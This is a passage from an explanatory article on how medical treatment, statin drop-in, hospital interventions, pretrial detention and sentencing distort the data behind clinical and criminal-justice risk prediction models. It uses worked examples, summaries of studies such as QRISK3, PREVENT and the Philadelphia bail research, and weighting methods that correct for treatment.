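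*Causal Mediation Analyses for the Natural Course of Hepatitis C* comes close to this case because only 1.1% of participants received treatment for the disease. The paper notes that ignoring treatment may understate the risk, but reports similar survival in treated and untreated patients. A small overall share is not quite enough to justify ignoring treatment, however, because the chance of treatment, p(x), can be much larger for some patients. If 11 people in 1,000 received treatment and all of them were among the 20 sickest, p(x) would be 55% for those 20.

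Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, used simulated data to measure how masking grows. They fitted a model to untreated people, 20% of whom had the outcome, so its predictions of risk without treatment were about right. Then they compared those predictions with the outcomes of similar people, some of whom had been treated, with treatment more common among those at higher risk. The table gives the number of recorded outcomes divided by the number predicted, so a value of 1 means no masking.

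| Share treated | Treatment cuts odds by 20% | By 50% | By 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

A weak treatment given to a quarter of the people masked 4% of the outcomes, while a strong treatment given to three-quarters of them masked about half.

A third defence is that people received the treatment regardless of their risk. Pajouheshnia and colleagues tested this with a treatment that halved the odds and was given to half the people at random. The AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.66. It fell to 0.63 when people at higher risk were more likely to be treated, and to 0.59 when nearly everyone with a risk above 18% was treated. But even random treatment reduced outcomes to 0.79 of the number expected. Random treatment may therefore have little effect on a score that only ranks people for a fixed number of places, but a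 cut-off such as 10% would still exclude people whose risk without treatment is above it.

The ranking is also reliable only if treatment does not help the higher-risk people so much more than the others that they end up with the lower recorded risk. In the two-group example, treatment lowers A's risk from 30% to 5% but B's only from 12% to 8%. Even if doctors treated a random 90% of each group, the recorded risks would be 7.5% for A and 8.4% for B, so A would still look safer.

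Outside trials, doctors rarely treat patients regardless of risk. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* notes that they typically consider a patient's predicted or perceived risk, along with life expectancy. Outsiders often cannot check the other two defences. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a review of models for heart disease and stroke, found that many studies report too little about treatment for other researchers to judge how it affected the results.

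### More data and better algorithms

Collecting more records reduces the random error in a risk estimate, but the estimate for group A will stay near the recorded risk of 7.5% and get no closer to 30%, the figure the doctor needs. The 95% margin of error around 7.5% is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 patients from the group and about 0.05 points with a million.

An algorithm that predicts recorded outcomes more accurately can give worse advice. In the artificial data in which recorded risk rises and then falls, logistic regression with a single severity measure can only fit a curve that keeps rising or keeps falling. Here it would rise, so the sickest people would still receive the highest scores. A more flexible algorithm could follow the rise and fall and would predict recorded outcomes more accurately, but it would score a person with a 90% risk without treatment below one with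 a 50% risk. Van Geloven and colleagues call such problems "structural" and argue that computing power cannot solve them.

Groenwold and colleagues measured how many wrong treatment decisions can result. They simulated datasets of 1,000 patients with two predictors of a bad outcome and a treatment that halved the odds of it. Riskier patients were more likely to receive the treatment. Because the data were simulated, the researchers knew each patient's true risk without treatment and could count how many patients a 10% threshold would wrongly leave untreated.

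A model that ignored treatment missed 24.9% of the patients whose true risk was above the threshold, while a model that included treatment as a predictor missed 6.3%. Their AUCs were similar, at 0.789 and 0.799, and each model's total number of predicted outcomes matched the number recorded. A developer who looked only at these usual accuracy checks would have had little reason to prefer the second model.

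Results from other versions of the simulation are consistent with the defences above. When treatment was random, the model that left it out still missed 20.8% of the patients who needed treatment, and the other model missed 5.8%. When treatment cut the odds by only 10% but riskier patients were still more likely to get it, the figures were 8.8% and 8.4%, so leaving it out made almost no difference.

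When riskier patients were more likely to receive treatment, including treatment in the model reduced the number of missed patients only if the model had both predictors. When Groenwold and colleagues left out one predictor in the first version of the simulation, the model that included treatment missed 40.9% of the patients who needed treatment, compared with 35.1% for the model that left treatment out. The treated patients were sicker in a way the model's data did not capture, so treatment looked less helpful than it was and the estimated risk without treatment was too low.

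A change in past practice can also change patients' scores when their condition is the same. Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, simulated a measure of patients' health over 24 hours in hospital, with a treatment that raised it for two hours at a time. They trained one version of an ordinary model on data from each of two treatment policies, then used both versions to score the same patients.

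The scores ran from 0 to 1 and differed by an average of 0.083 between the two policies. The reported rank correlation of 0.857 implies that about 7% of all pairs of patients changed order. The AUC, measured against the patients' true condition without treatment, was 0.853 under the first policy and 0.832 under the second. Schulam and Saria also trained a model to predict what would happen without treatment. Its scores differed by only 0.001 between the two policies, and its AUC was 0.872 under both.

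They then tried a third policy, which broke the assumptions this method needs, including no unmeasured confounding. The model designed to ignore past practice now gave scores that differed by 0.128 from its scores under the first policy, and about 22% of pairs changed order. Its AUC fell to 0.829, lower than the ordinary model's under either of the first two policies.

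## Treatment that starts after the prediction is made

Many risk scores predict outcomes years ahead, and a person who is untreated when the score is calculated may start treatment long before that period ends. Epidemiologists call this treatment drop-in. Fitting a model only to people who are untreated at the start does not remove its effect, because their outcomes still reflect drugs they began taking later.

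### QRISK3 and statins

QRISK3 estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease, mainly heart disease and stroke, within ten years. British doctors use it to decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol, usually at a risk of 10% or more. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) built it from the records of 7.89 million patients in England, as they describe in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*. They excluded anyone already taking a statin and followed each remaining patient until the patient was diagnosed with cardiovascular disease, died or left the practice, or the study ended. They kept following patients who started a statin during the study, and the model has no term for starting one.

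Suppose 1,000 men have the same readings, and 120 of them would develop cardiovascular disease within ten years without statins. If 800 start a statin straight away and it cuts their risk by a quarter, the records will show 24 cases among the untreated men and 72 among the treated, or 9.6% overall. The next man with these readings will score just below the 10% threshold. His doctor may tell him that he doesn't need a statin, although his score is that low only because other men took one.

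Drop-in is common. Liang, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment drop-in in a contemporary cohort used to derive cardiovascular risk prediction*, followed 1.4 million New Zealanders who were taking no drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol at the start. Over 12 years, these people were on such drugs for 14% of the total follow-up time. The share was 12% among people with a five-year risk below 5%, and between 31% and 37% in the higher-risk groups.

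These figures allow a rough estimate of the masking. If people spend a third of the follow-up on a drug that cuts risk by a quarter, their observed risk will be about 8% lower than it would have been without the drug. An untreated risk of 10% would then appear as 9.2%, a much smaller error than in the pneumonia examples.

Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, used the records of 1.7 million people in England, about 238,000 of whom started statins during the study, to measure the difference. They took the effect of statins from trials instead of estimating it from the records. Their model splits each person's follow-up at the first statin prescription and assumes that the rate of cardiovascular disease is 25% lower from then on. They estimate risk without statins by leaving out that reduction.

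The estimates rose slightly. For men aged 65, the average ten-year risk went from 17.3% to 18.5%, and for women of the same age from 9.9% to 10.4%. Among people aged 40 to 85, the share at or above the 10% threshold rose from 55.6% to 57.1% of men and from 33.5% to 34.8% of women. The correction was largest between the ages of 60 and 70, when many people were already above the threshold because of their age, so few treatment decisions would change.

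The true effect of statin drop-in may be smaller still, because the records show prescriptions, not whether patients took the tablets. On the other hand, Xu and colleagues did not correct for blood pressure drugs that people started during follow-up.

In their *Invited Commentary* on the study, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) praise the method because it doesn't require the records to contain everything that led doctors to prescribe. It does require the trial result to hold for ordinary patients. Sperrin and colleagues also call the model's test partly "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because Xu and colleagues checked the predictions against outcomes they had adjusted using the same 25%.

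### QR4 and PREVENT

QRISK3's successor, QR4, handles later statins the same way. In *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2024) again excluded people who were taking statins at the start and describe no adjustment for statins begun afterwards. They added an adjustment for the chance of dying of something else first, which lowers older people's scores but does not correct for drop-in.

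Switching from QRISK3 to QR4 moved 81,146 people in the English test group from above the 10% threshold to below it, and only 3,554 the other way. QR4's allowance for other deaths explains little of this. When the researchers refitted QRISK3's variables to the newer records without that allowance, switching from that refitted model to QR4 moved only 12,791 people below the threshold. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from the newer records. Wider statin use could be one reason for the lower recorded risks, but the study was not designed to separate its effect from other causes.

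In the United States, the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations in 2023, and a 2026 guideline recommends them. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* compared PREVENT and the new guideline's thresholds with the older equations and thresholds in 6,098 people. The share of people recommended a statin fell from 55.2% with the older equations and thresholds to 50.4% with the new ones.

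In *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025) tested whether PREVENT's lower estimates hold for people who stay off statins. They note that PREVENT's developers had not fully accounted for statins started during follow-up. They studied 193,885 people in California who were not taking statins at first, 48.8% of whom filled at least one statin prescription in the next ten years. Among people with a PREVENT risk between 7.5% and 10%, the average prediction was 8.6%, and 8.1% had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease. Within this group, the rate was 13.5% for people who never filled a statin prescription and 6.1% for those who did.

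Lee and colleagues conclude that PREVENT underestimates risk without statins. That is plausible, but the 13.5% is probably much too high. The difference between 13.5% and 6.1% is a 55% reduction, more than twice that found in trials, even though only 11% of the statin users had the drug for more than 80% of the follow-up.

Part of the gap comes from how the study sorted people. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year, before any prescription, counted as never having used statins. To count as a user, a person had to go without a heart attack or stroke until they filled a prescription. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because users could not have had either one before their treatment began.

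The trial result gives a more realistic limit. The study's figures imply that about 73% of this risk group filled a statin prescription. Even if all of them had taken the drugs from the first day and cut their risk by a quarter, the whole group's risk without statins would be about 9.9%.

### Why dropping the people who start treatment fails

Training the model only on people who never started treatment selects them by what happened after the prediction was made. It also leaves a group that doctors had reason not to treat.

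Suppose 1,000 people look the same at their first visit. A year later, 500 have got worse and 500 are stable. Without treatment, 30% of those who got worse and 10% of those who are stable would have a heart attack, so at the first visit the risk without treatment is 20%. Doctors treat 400 of the people who got worse and 100 of the stable ones, and the treatment halves their risk.

| | Got worse | Stable | Total |
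|---|---|---|---|
| Never treated | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Heart attacks among them | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Treated | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Heart attacks among them | 60 | 5 | 65 |

A model that ignores treatment estimates the risk at 13.5%, from 135 heart attacks among 1,000 people. Dropping everyone who started treatment leaves 70 heart attacks among 500 people, or 14%, which is hardly better. The drug no longer affects the figure, but four-fifths of the remaining people are stable, compared with half at the start.

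Developers can avoid the timing error by ending each person's follow-up when treatment starts, which still counts the untreated months before it. But the people who remain in follow-up are those whose doctors saw less reason to treat them. According to *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* (Sperrin, Martin and colleagues, 2018), this approach is valid only if starting treatment depends only on the risk factors recorded at the first visit.

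Adding the later measurements to the risk model as predictors would not work either. Next year's cholesterol is unknown when the score is calculated, and for people who start a statin, the later reading already reflects part of the drug's benefit.

### Weighting one patient over three periods

Sperrin and colleagues propose a marginal structural model, which uses the later measurements to weight each person. In the example, only one in five of the people who got worse went untreated, so each of those untreated people counts five times. Four in five of the stable people went untreated, so each of those counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of heart attacks is 30 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 200 among a weighted total of 1,000 people, which gives the correct risk of 20%.

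With several periods, the calculation repeats for each one. For example, a man might visit his doctor once a year for three years, have his cholesterol rise after the first year, and never start a statin.

First, the developer fits two models of the chance that an untreated patient starts treatment in a given year. One uses only the facts from the first visit, and the other also uses all the measurements since. For each year, the developer then divides the man's chance of *not* starting under the first model by the same chance under the second:

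| Year | Chance of starting, first-visit facts only | Chance of starting, all facts so far | Factor for not starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.90 / 0.90 = 1.00 |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33 |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.60 |

Multiplying the factors gives him a weight of 2.13. He stands in for other men who were similar to him at the first visit, whose cholesterol also rose, and who were therefore given statins. A man whose cholesterol fell, and whose chance of starting was 10% every year, would have a weight of only 0.79.

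In general, with Tₖ for treatment in period k, X₀ for the facts at the first visit and Xₖ for the measurements at the start of period k, a person's weight is

w = ∏ₖ P(Tₖ | earlier treatment, X₀) / P(Tₖ | earlier treatment, X₀, …, Xₖ)

where each probability is for the treatment decision that the doctor actually made. The top half keeps the weights from becoming larger than necessary. It can leave in differences that depend on X₀, because the risk model adjusts for those anyway.

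The last step is to fit the risk model to the weighted data:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β · X₀ + γ₁T₁ + γ₂T₂ + γ₃T₃

People who started treatment stay in the data with their own weights, and their outcomes help estimate the treatment effects γ. For a new patient, the doctor enters only the facts from today's visit, and the program sets every T to 0. The result is the risk if the patient starts no treatment in any of the three periods. (Whether a score should describe that future, or one in which later treatment remains possible, is a separate choice.)

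Sperrin and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients, half of whom were on treatment at each of two time points. When the treatment threshold was 40% and the drug did not change the later risk factor, the marginal structural model selected 29.2% of patients for treatment, while a model that ignored treatment selected 2.9%. Fitting a model only to people who were untreated at the start raised the lower figure to 14.9%, which closed less than half of the gap.

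They also applied it to the records of almost 3 million people in England. At the 10% threshold for heart risk, 26.2% qualified for statins, compared with 22.6% under a model that ignored later statin use.

That is a larger difference than Xu and colleagues found, and statins probably do not explain most of it. Only 5.7% of the people started a statin, and according to the model, the drug cut the odds of cardiovascular disease by about 10%. These figures imply that statins prevented less than 1% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred, or a few per cent if the people who started them were at much higher risk than the rest. The weights also corrected for people who left the database, which may account for part of the difference.

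The estimated 10% reduction is a reason for caution, because trials found a 25% reduction. Some patients may have stopped taking the drug. Doctors may also have prescribed statins for reasons missing from the records, which would make the drug look less effective than it is.

A marginal structural model requires overlap and no unmeasured confounding in every period, and overlap becomes harder to achieve as the number of periods grows. If a certain kind of patient has only a 5% chance of staying untreated in each of three periods, one in 8,000 such patients will stay untreated throughout. Before any adjustment from the numerator of the weighting formula, that patient would have to represent all 8,000.

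### Repeat visits and several treatments

Patients often return for a new score after starting treatment, and may be choosing between several options. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia had heard of doctors entering a lower weight into QRISK to show patients how much a diet would lower their risk. The model was not built to estimate that benefit, because its weight term describes how risk differs between heavier and lighter people, and losing weight may not remove all of that difference.

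In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted several models to the records of 4 million people. Their example is an imaginary 65-year-old patient, Jane, who has diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model predicts that her ten-year heart risk is 15.3% without blood pressure drugs and 17.7% with them, probably because people who take these drugs have had more trouble with their blood pressure.

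Replacing the drug term with the effect found in trials corrects the direction of the drugs' effect in the model. Jane's predicted risk is now 17.3% without the drugs and 12.8% with them. She starts treatment and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. When the doctor enters the new reading, her predicted risk on treatment drops further, to 11.1%. The model has counted the benefit twice, once through the drug term and once through the lower blood pressure.

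One solution is to keep using her blood pressure reading from before treatment. At both visits, her risk is then 17.5% without the drugs and 13.0% with them. This assumes that her blood pressure would have stayed at 140 without the drugs, and it becomes impractical when several treatments affect several measurements.

For those cases, Sperrin and colleagues combine two models. An ordinary risk model gives Jane's risk at her first visit, 16.9%. A second model then adjusts it for changes in blood pressure, cholesterol and weight, with the effect of each change taken from published studies. The options can now be compared:

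| Change | Jane's ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| None | 16.9% |
| Diet that lowers her body mass index from 30 to 25 | 15.2% |
| Statin | 12.6% |
| Drugs that lower her blood pressure to 120 | 10.7% |
| All measurements at healthy levels | 6.2% |

If she then loses the weight and her cholesterol falls by 1 mmol/L, the doctor enters these changes and gets a new risk of 12.8%, without counting anything twice.

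The model assumes that two treatments with the same effect on blood pressure prevent the same amount of heart disease through that effect. Any other benefit or harm of a treatment needs its own term in the model. Sperrin and colleagues tried to check the predictions by weighting people who had kept to one treatment plan. The predictions looked wrong, but a few people had enormous weights, and the same method estimated treatment effects in the opposite direction to the known ones. The check therefore could not show whether the model or the weighting was at fault.

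### Hours instead of years on the ward

Hospitals use deterioration models to warn staff that a patient may soon need intensive care or have a cardiac arrest, and sepsis models to warn that a patient may be developing sepsis. These models may update their scores many times a day. For heart disease, a developer could limit treatment drop-in by predicting over a short period, since few people start a statin in any one month. A short period helps less on a ward, where a patient can deteriorate and be rescued within a few hours.

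Suppose a woman's blood pressure drops at two in the morning, a doctor gives her fluids and antibiotics, and she is stable by breakfast. In the training data, her two o'clock reading is labeled "no event", the same as a healthy patient's. If staff usually rescue such patients, the model will predict a fairly low risk for patients whose blood pressure suddenly drops.

Weighting is unlikely to solve this for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly everyone in obvious shock, so there are few untreated patients to weight. Those few may also be unusual, for example because they are dying and have declined further treatment.

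Paxton, Niculescu-Mizil and Saria (2013) discussed the problem in *Developing Predictive Models Using Electronic Medical Records*, with septic shock as their example. Dyagilev and Saria (2016), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring Due to Interventions*, tried to avoid it by training on comparisons instead of later outcomes. Clinicians can say at which of two moments a patient was sicker, even though they often cannot say exactly how ill the patient was. The model learns to give the sicker moment a higher score, so successful treatment afterwards does not change the label. In simulations, changes in treatment patterns affected this score less than outcome-based scores. However, it measures severity, not the probability of an event, so a hospital cannot compare it with a threshold such as 10%.

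Staff actions can raise a patient's risk score. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal definition. If the model has access to these orders, it can learn that they tend to come before a sepsis diagnosis. Its predictions will then be accurate but of little use, because the alert arrives after the doctor has acted.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. At the University of Michigan's hospital, they studied a sepsis model made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the definition of sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after staff had begun to test or treat for sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing.

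## Detention and later offending

Statins and hospital care mostly change a recorded outcome in one direction, but jail can change it in either. Police cannot arrest a man in the community while he is in jail, so detention lowers his recorded offending for as long as it lasts. After release, he may offend more than before, having lost his job, his home or contact with his family. He may also offend less, if jail frightened him or he found help there. A record of whether police arrested him within two years combines all these effects.

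### Arrests prevented and arrests caused

Suppose police would arrest a certain kind of defendant an average of 0.01 times a month if a judge released him, or 0.24 times over 24 months. If the judge instead detains him for the first 6 months, he has no arrests in that time. If his arrest rate then rises by a third, to 0.0133 a month, he has 18 × 0.0133 = 0.24 expected arrests over the remaining 18 months, the same total as if he had been released.

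Jailing 1,000 men of this kind prevented 60 arrests and caused 60 later ones. An analyst who compared these men with 1,000 similar men who were released would count about 240 arrests in each group and might wrongly conclude that jail made no difference.

In general, let λ be the monthly arrest rate without detention, d the months in jail, H the months of follow-up and g the proportional rise in the rate after release. Then

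expected arrests if released = λ · H

expected arrests if detained = λ · (1 + g) · (H − d)

The two are equal when g = d / (H − d), which is 6/18 in the example. If jail lowers later offending, g is negative and both effects reduce the count.

The apparent effect of jail therefore depends on how long the analyst follows people. For the same men, if the higher rate lasts:

| Months since the bail hearing | Arrests per 1,000 men if released | Arrests per 1,000 if detained for 6 months |
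|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 0 |
| 12 | 120 | 80 |
| 24 | 240 | 240 |
| 36 | 360 | 400 |
| 60 | 600 | 720 |

The comparison also depends on when the count starts. If the analyst follows each man for two years from the day he leaves jail, the detained group has 320 arrests and the released group 240.

Short jail stays prevent few arrests. A month in jail is long enough for someone to lose a job, and a rise of about 4% in the arrest rate after release is enough to cancel the benefit of that month over two years.

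### What the bail studies found

In the United States, a judge usually decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant can go home to await trial. The judge often sets money bail, a sum the defendant must post to get out. Dobbie and Yang (2021) report in *The US Pretrial System* that 34% of felony defendants in the 75 largest counties stayed in jail in 2009 because they did not pay bail.

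*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) covers about 421,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Courts there assign bail judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others, so comparing the defendants of lenient and strict judges can isolate the effect of release. The researchers also compared released and detained defendants directly, adjusting for recorded features such as the charge, earlier offences and earnings. The table shows how much release within three days of the hearing changed each outcome, in percentage points.

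| Outcome | Adjusting for recorded features | Comparing lenient and strict judges |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date (Philadelphia only) | +1.0 | +15.6 |
| New arrest before the case ended | +6.6 | +18.9 |
| New arrest after the case ended | −4.9 | −12.1 |
| Any new arrest within two years | −1.5 | +1.5 |

In the comparison of judges, release led to many more arrests before the case ended and many fewer afterwards, with a net effect close to zero over two years. The middle rows don't add up to the last one because someone arrested in both periods counts only once in the two-year figure. The two-year estimate has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the true effect of release could plausibly be between 11 points fewer and 14 points more.

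The gap between the columns matters for risk models. In the ordinary comparison, which adjusts for everything on file, release barely seems to affect missed court dates, probably because the people who stay in jail are worse risks in ways the files do not show. When the researchers reweighted this comparison to resemble the defendants on whom judges disagree, the estimate rose only from 1.0 to 2.1. A developer who corrects for detention using the same features could therefore badly underestimate how many missed court dates detention prevents.

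Release shortened a defendant's time in jail before the end of the case by only 14 days on average, which makes the 18.9-point effect on arrests harder to explain. Released defendants' cases also lasted 41 days longer, which left more time for a new arrest before the case ended. But Dobbie and colleagues got similar results when they divided everyone's follow-up at the same point, the median length of a case. Another possible explanation is that the risk of a new arrest is unusually high in the first days after the old one, whereas the invented example assumes a steady rate.

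During the pandemic, California set bail at zero for most misdemeanours and felonies. The Public Policy Institute of California, in *What Happened When California Suspended Bail during COVID*, estimated that the policy raised the chance of a new arrest within 30 days by 8.2 percentage points, from an average of 14.6%. Most of the increase came in the first six days, when many of the people released would otherwise have been in jail.

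The Philadelphia and Miami results apply to only about 13% of defendants, those whom the most lenient judge would release and the strictest would hold. Every judge would have released another 51% and held the remaining 36%. The study provides no evidence on how that 36%, whom a judge may worry about most, would behave if released.

The study by Dobbie and colleagues suggests why detention might raise later offending. Detention made a conviction 14 percentage points more likely, mostly because more defendants pleaded guilty. It also made defendants 9.4 percentage points less likely to have a formal job three to four years later. Dobbie and colleagues think employers were less willing to hire people with a criminal record.

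Gupta, Hansman and Frenchman (2016), in *The Heavy Costs of High Bail*, used differences between judges to study money bail. They estimated that bail raised the chance of a new charge by 0.7 percentage points a year, or 6% to 9%. In Philadelphia alone, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It became statistically significant only when they added data from Pittsburgh, where the assignment of judges was not random but depended on the place and time of the arrest.

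Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson analysed 380,689 misdemeanour cases from Harris County, Texas, in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (2017). They compared defendants who stayed in jail with defendants who posted bail within a week and had the same bail amount, similar charges and similar records. Detention reduced offending at first, but by 18 months after the bail hearing, detained defendants had 30% more new felony charges and 20% more new misdemeanour charges than similar defendants who got out.

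The weakness of this design is that people who can pay a $500 bail differ from people who cannot. Poverty may lead to more arrests, and the researchers could measure it only roughly, through postcodes and requests for a free lawyer. A natural experiment based on the timing of hearings supported their results for convictions and sentences, but it was too imprecise to determine detention's effect on later charges.

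### Where the studies disagree

Estimates of the net effect of detention on later offending range from about zero, in the study by Dobbie and colleagues, to a rise of 20% or 30% in Harris County. Dobbie and Yang report that Leslie and Pope (2017) found the two effects partly cancelled out in New York felony cases.

These results conflict less than they appear to. If 40% of released people have a new arrest within two years, a 20% rise is 8 percentage points, which the Philadelphia and Miami study does not rule out. Misdemeanour defendants also tend to spend less time in jail, so detention prevents fewer arrests and any increase in offending after release makes up more of the net effect. If a one-month stay led to a 20% net rise in charges over 18 months, the monthly rate after release would have to be about 27% higher, since only 17 of the 18 months remain.

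Gupta and colleagues estimated the effect of money bail rather than detention. About half of the Philadelphia defendants who received money bail posted it, so the estimate combines people who paid and went home with people who stayed in jail. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that money bail made people more likely to appear in court, while Dobbie and colleagues found that detention did. But Gupta's two measures recorded missed court dates for only 0.1% and 1% of Philadelphia defendants, compared with 10% to 13% in earlier research on the city, and data this incomplete could easily hide an effect.

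*No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) studies a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. The programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, though the rise in arrests could be due to chance. Both increases are much smaller than those found in Philadelphia and Miami, probably in part because they are averages over everyone in the programme, many of whom would soon have been released anyway. The figure for arrests before trial also leaves out any later offending that the programme prevented by keeping people out of jail.

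Loeffler and Nagin, in *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism*, reviewed studies that used random assignment of judges or sharp steps in sentencing rules. Most found that prison after conviction had little effect on reoffending, while the evidence on pretrial detention increasingly pointed to harm. An earlier review, *Imprisonment and Reoffending*, concluded that prison had no effect or slightly increased offending compared with sentences served in the community.

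Loeffler and Nagin also report differences between prisons and between countries, which an average near zero can conceal. In Norway, where prisons emphasize training and work more, Bhuller and colleagues found that imprisonment reduced later crime. According to *Incarceration and Desistance*, some rigorous studies find that the length of a sentence makes no difference to reoffending, while others find somewhat less reoffending after longer terms.

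### How detention distorts a risk score

If a court's database records no missed court dates for jailed defendants, detention works like a treatment that removes all risk. The recorded risk for defendants with characteristics x is then (1 − p(x)) · r₀(x), where p(x) is the probability of detention and r₀(x) is the risk of missing a court date if released.

Suppose 40% of group A would miss court if released, and judges jail 70% of the group until trial. Jailed people can't miss court, so the database shows a risk of 12%. In group B, 20% would miss court if released and judges jail 10%, so the recorded risk is 18%. Group B wrongly appears riskier than group A, the same reversal as in the two groups of hospital patients. A model trained only on released people can recover the 40% and 20% if there is no unmeasured confounding.

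In practice, detention often ends before the case does. In the Philadelphia and Miami data, "detained" meant at least three days in jail. Of those people, 15.5% had a new arrest before their case ended, and in Philadelphia 12.1% missed a court date. Treating all their outcomes as missing would discard real data. But taking the absence of a new arrest or missed court date as proof of reliability would ignore the time they spent in jail. The developer needs to know how many days each person was free.

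A developer could argue that a score predicting arrests over two years is close to the risk without detention. About 44% of the defendants in the study spent at least three days in jail. If release affected all of them as much as it affected the 13% on whom judges disagree, detention masked about 8 percentage points of the risk of arrest before the case ended, but less than 1 point of the two-year risk.

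That argument depends on the two effects cancelling for each kind of defendant as well as on average. Suppose people in two groups would average 0.24 arrests each over two years if released, but past judges jailed all of them for the first six months. In one group, most people had jobs and lost them, and the group's arrest rate after release rose by half, to 0.015 a month per person. In the other group, the rate stayed at 0.01. Over the two years, the first group therefore averaged 0.27 recorded arrests per person and the second 0.18. The model will score people with jobs as 50% riskier, and a judge who detains people with high scores will jail those whose arrest rate rises most after jail.

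Detention can also change the inputs to a later risk score. It makes a guilty plea more likely, so two people who were equally likely to offend can have different criminal records at their next bail hearing. Because most scores count earlier convictions, the one who was detained may appear riskier even if he has behaved no differently since.

### Sentences that already reflect predicted risk

Judges have long given harsher sentences to people they expected to reoffend. Bushway and Smith (2007), in *Sentencing Using Statistical Treatment Rules*, argue that researchers who ignored this misread the evidence on how well offending can be predicted. Researchers would have to remove the effect of past sentencing from the data before judging what a risk score could achieve.

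Suppose that on probation, 60% of young offenders with long criminal records would be arrested again within three years, compared with 25% of older first offenders. Judges put the older first offenders on probation and send the young offenders to prison for two of the three years. The young offenders then have only one year in which they could be arrested, and at a steady rate about 26% of them are. The recorded arrest rates are then 26% and 25%, so age and criminal history seem to predict almost nothing.

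The predictors looked useless because judges were already acting on them. A researcher might wrongly conclude that nobody can tell high-risk offenders from the rest, and that judges may as well sentence everyone alike. If judges took this advice and gave everyone probation, the 60% would appear.

A defender of existing scores can reply that many studies of reoffending count from release, so time in prison does not lower the figure. Only the after-effects of prison could then distort the comparison, and most of the studies that Loeffler and Nagin reviewed found these to be small on average. The objection is therefore much weaker for a score that predicts arrests after release than for one that counts from the day of sentencing. It still applies, because the after-effects vary from prison to prison, and people who serve long sentences come out at an older age, when people commit fewer crimes.

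### Counting only what happens before trial

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) avoided most of these difficulties by choosing a narrower outcome. They trained an algorithm on New York City arrests to predict whether a defendant would miss court if released. New York law required judges to base bail decisions on flight risk alone, so this outcome matched the judges' official task.

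For a defendant who stays in jail until his case ends, the risk with treatment, r₁, is zero, so the benefit of detention is

b(x) = r₀(x) − 0 = r₀(x)

The people with the highest risk if released are then the people whose detention prevents the most missed dates. The researchers could therefore treat bail as mainly a prediction problem, without estimating the effect of jail separately. They still had to deal with selective labels, which they did partly by comparing lenient judges with strict ones.

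In one simulation, ranking defendants by the algorithm's predictions reduced what the researchers called crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, take these results to suggest that unrecorded factors, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's manner, lead judges to make errors, even though seeing defendants in person might have been expected to give judges an advantage over the algorithm. In their own study, among defendants whom judges only just decided to release, white defendants were at least 22 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be rearrested before their case ended, which suggests that judges had set a stricter standard for Black defendants.

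Counting arrests only until the case ends leaves out detention's later effects, such as the 12-point rise in later arrests that Dobbie and colleagues found. Including later arrests can also change who should be detained first. Suppose defendant A has an expected 0.02 arrests a month and B has 0.01, and each would spend six months in jail. Detaining A prevents 0.12 arrests before trial and detaining B prevents 0.06, so a pretrial score ranks A first. But if jail raises A's later arrest rate by half, it causes 0.18 extra arrests over the 18 months after release. If it leaves B's rate unchanged, then detaining A increases total arrests and detaining B reduces them.

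Defenders can point out that bail judges are legally tasked with assessing conduct before trial, not crimes that jail might cause years later. Leaving out later crimes also affects the two simulated policies differently. The policy that jails 41.9% fewer people with no more pretrial crime looks even better if jail raises later offending. The policy that keeps the jail equally full is harder to judge, because it replaces some detainees with others, and nobody knows whether jail would harm the new ones more.

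### Court reminders and outdated scores

Supportive measures can also make an old risk score wrong. Many people who miss court do not intend to flee. Dobbie and Yang report that 17% of released felony defendants in large counties missed a court date in 2009, but only 3% had not returned within a year. Some had probably forgotten the date or misunderstood the summons. In New York, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that clearer summons forms and text-message reminders reduced missed appearances by 13% to 21%.

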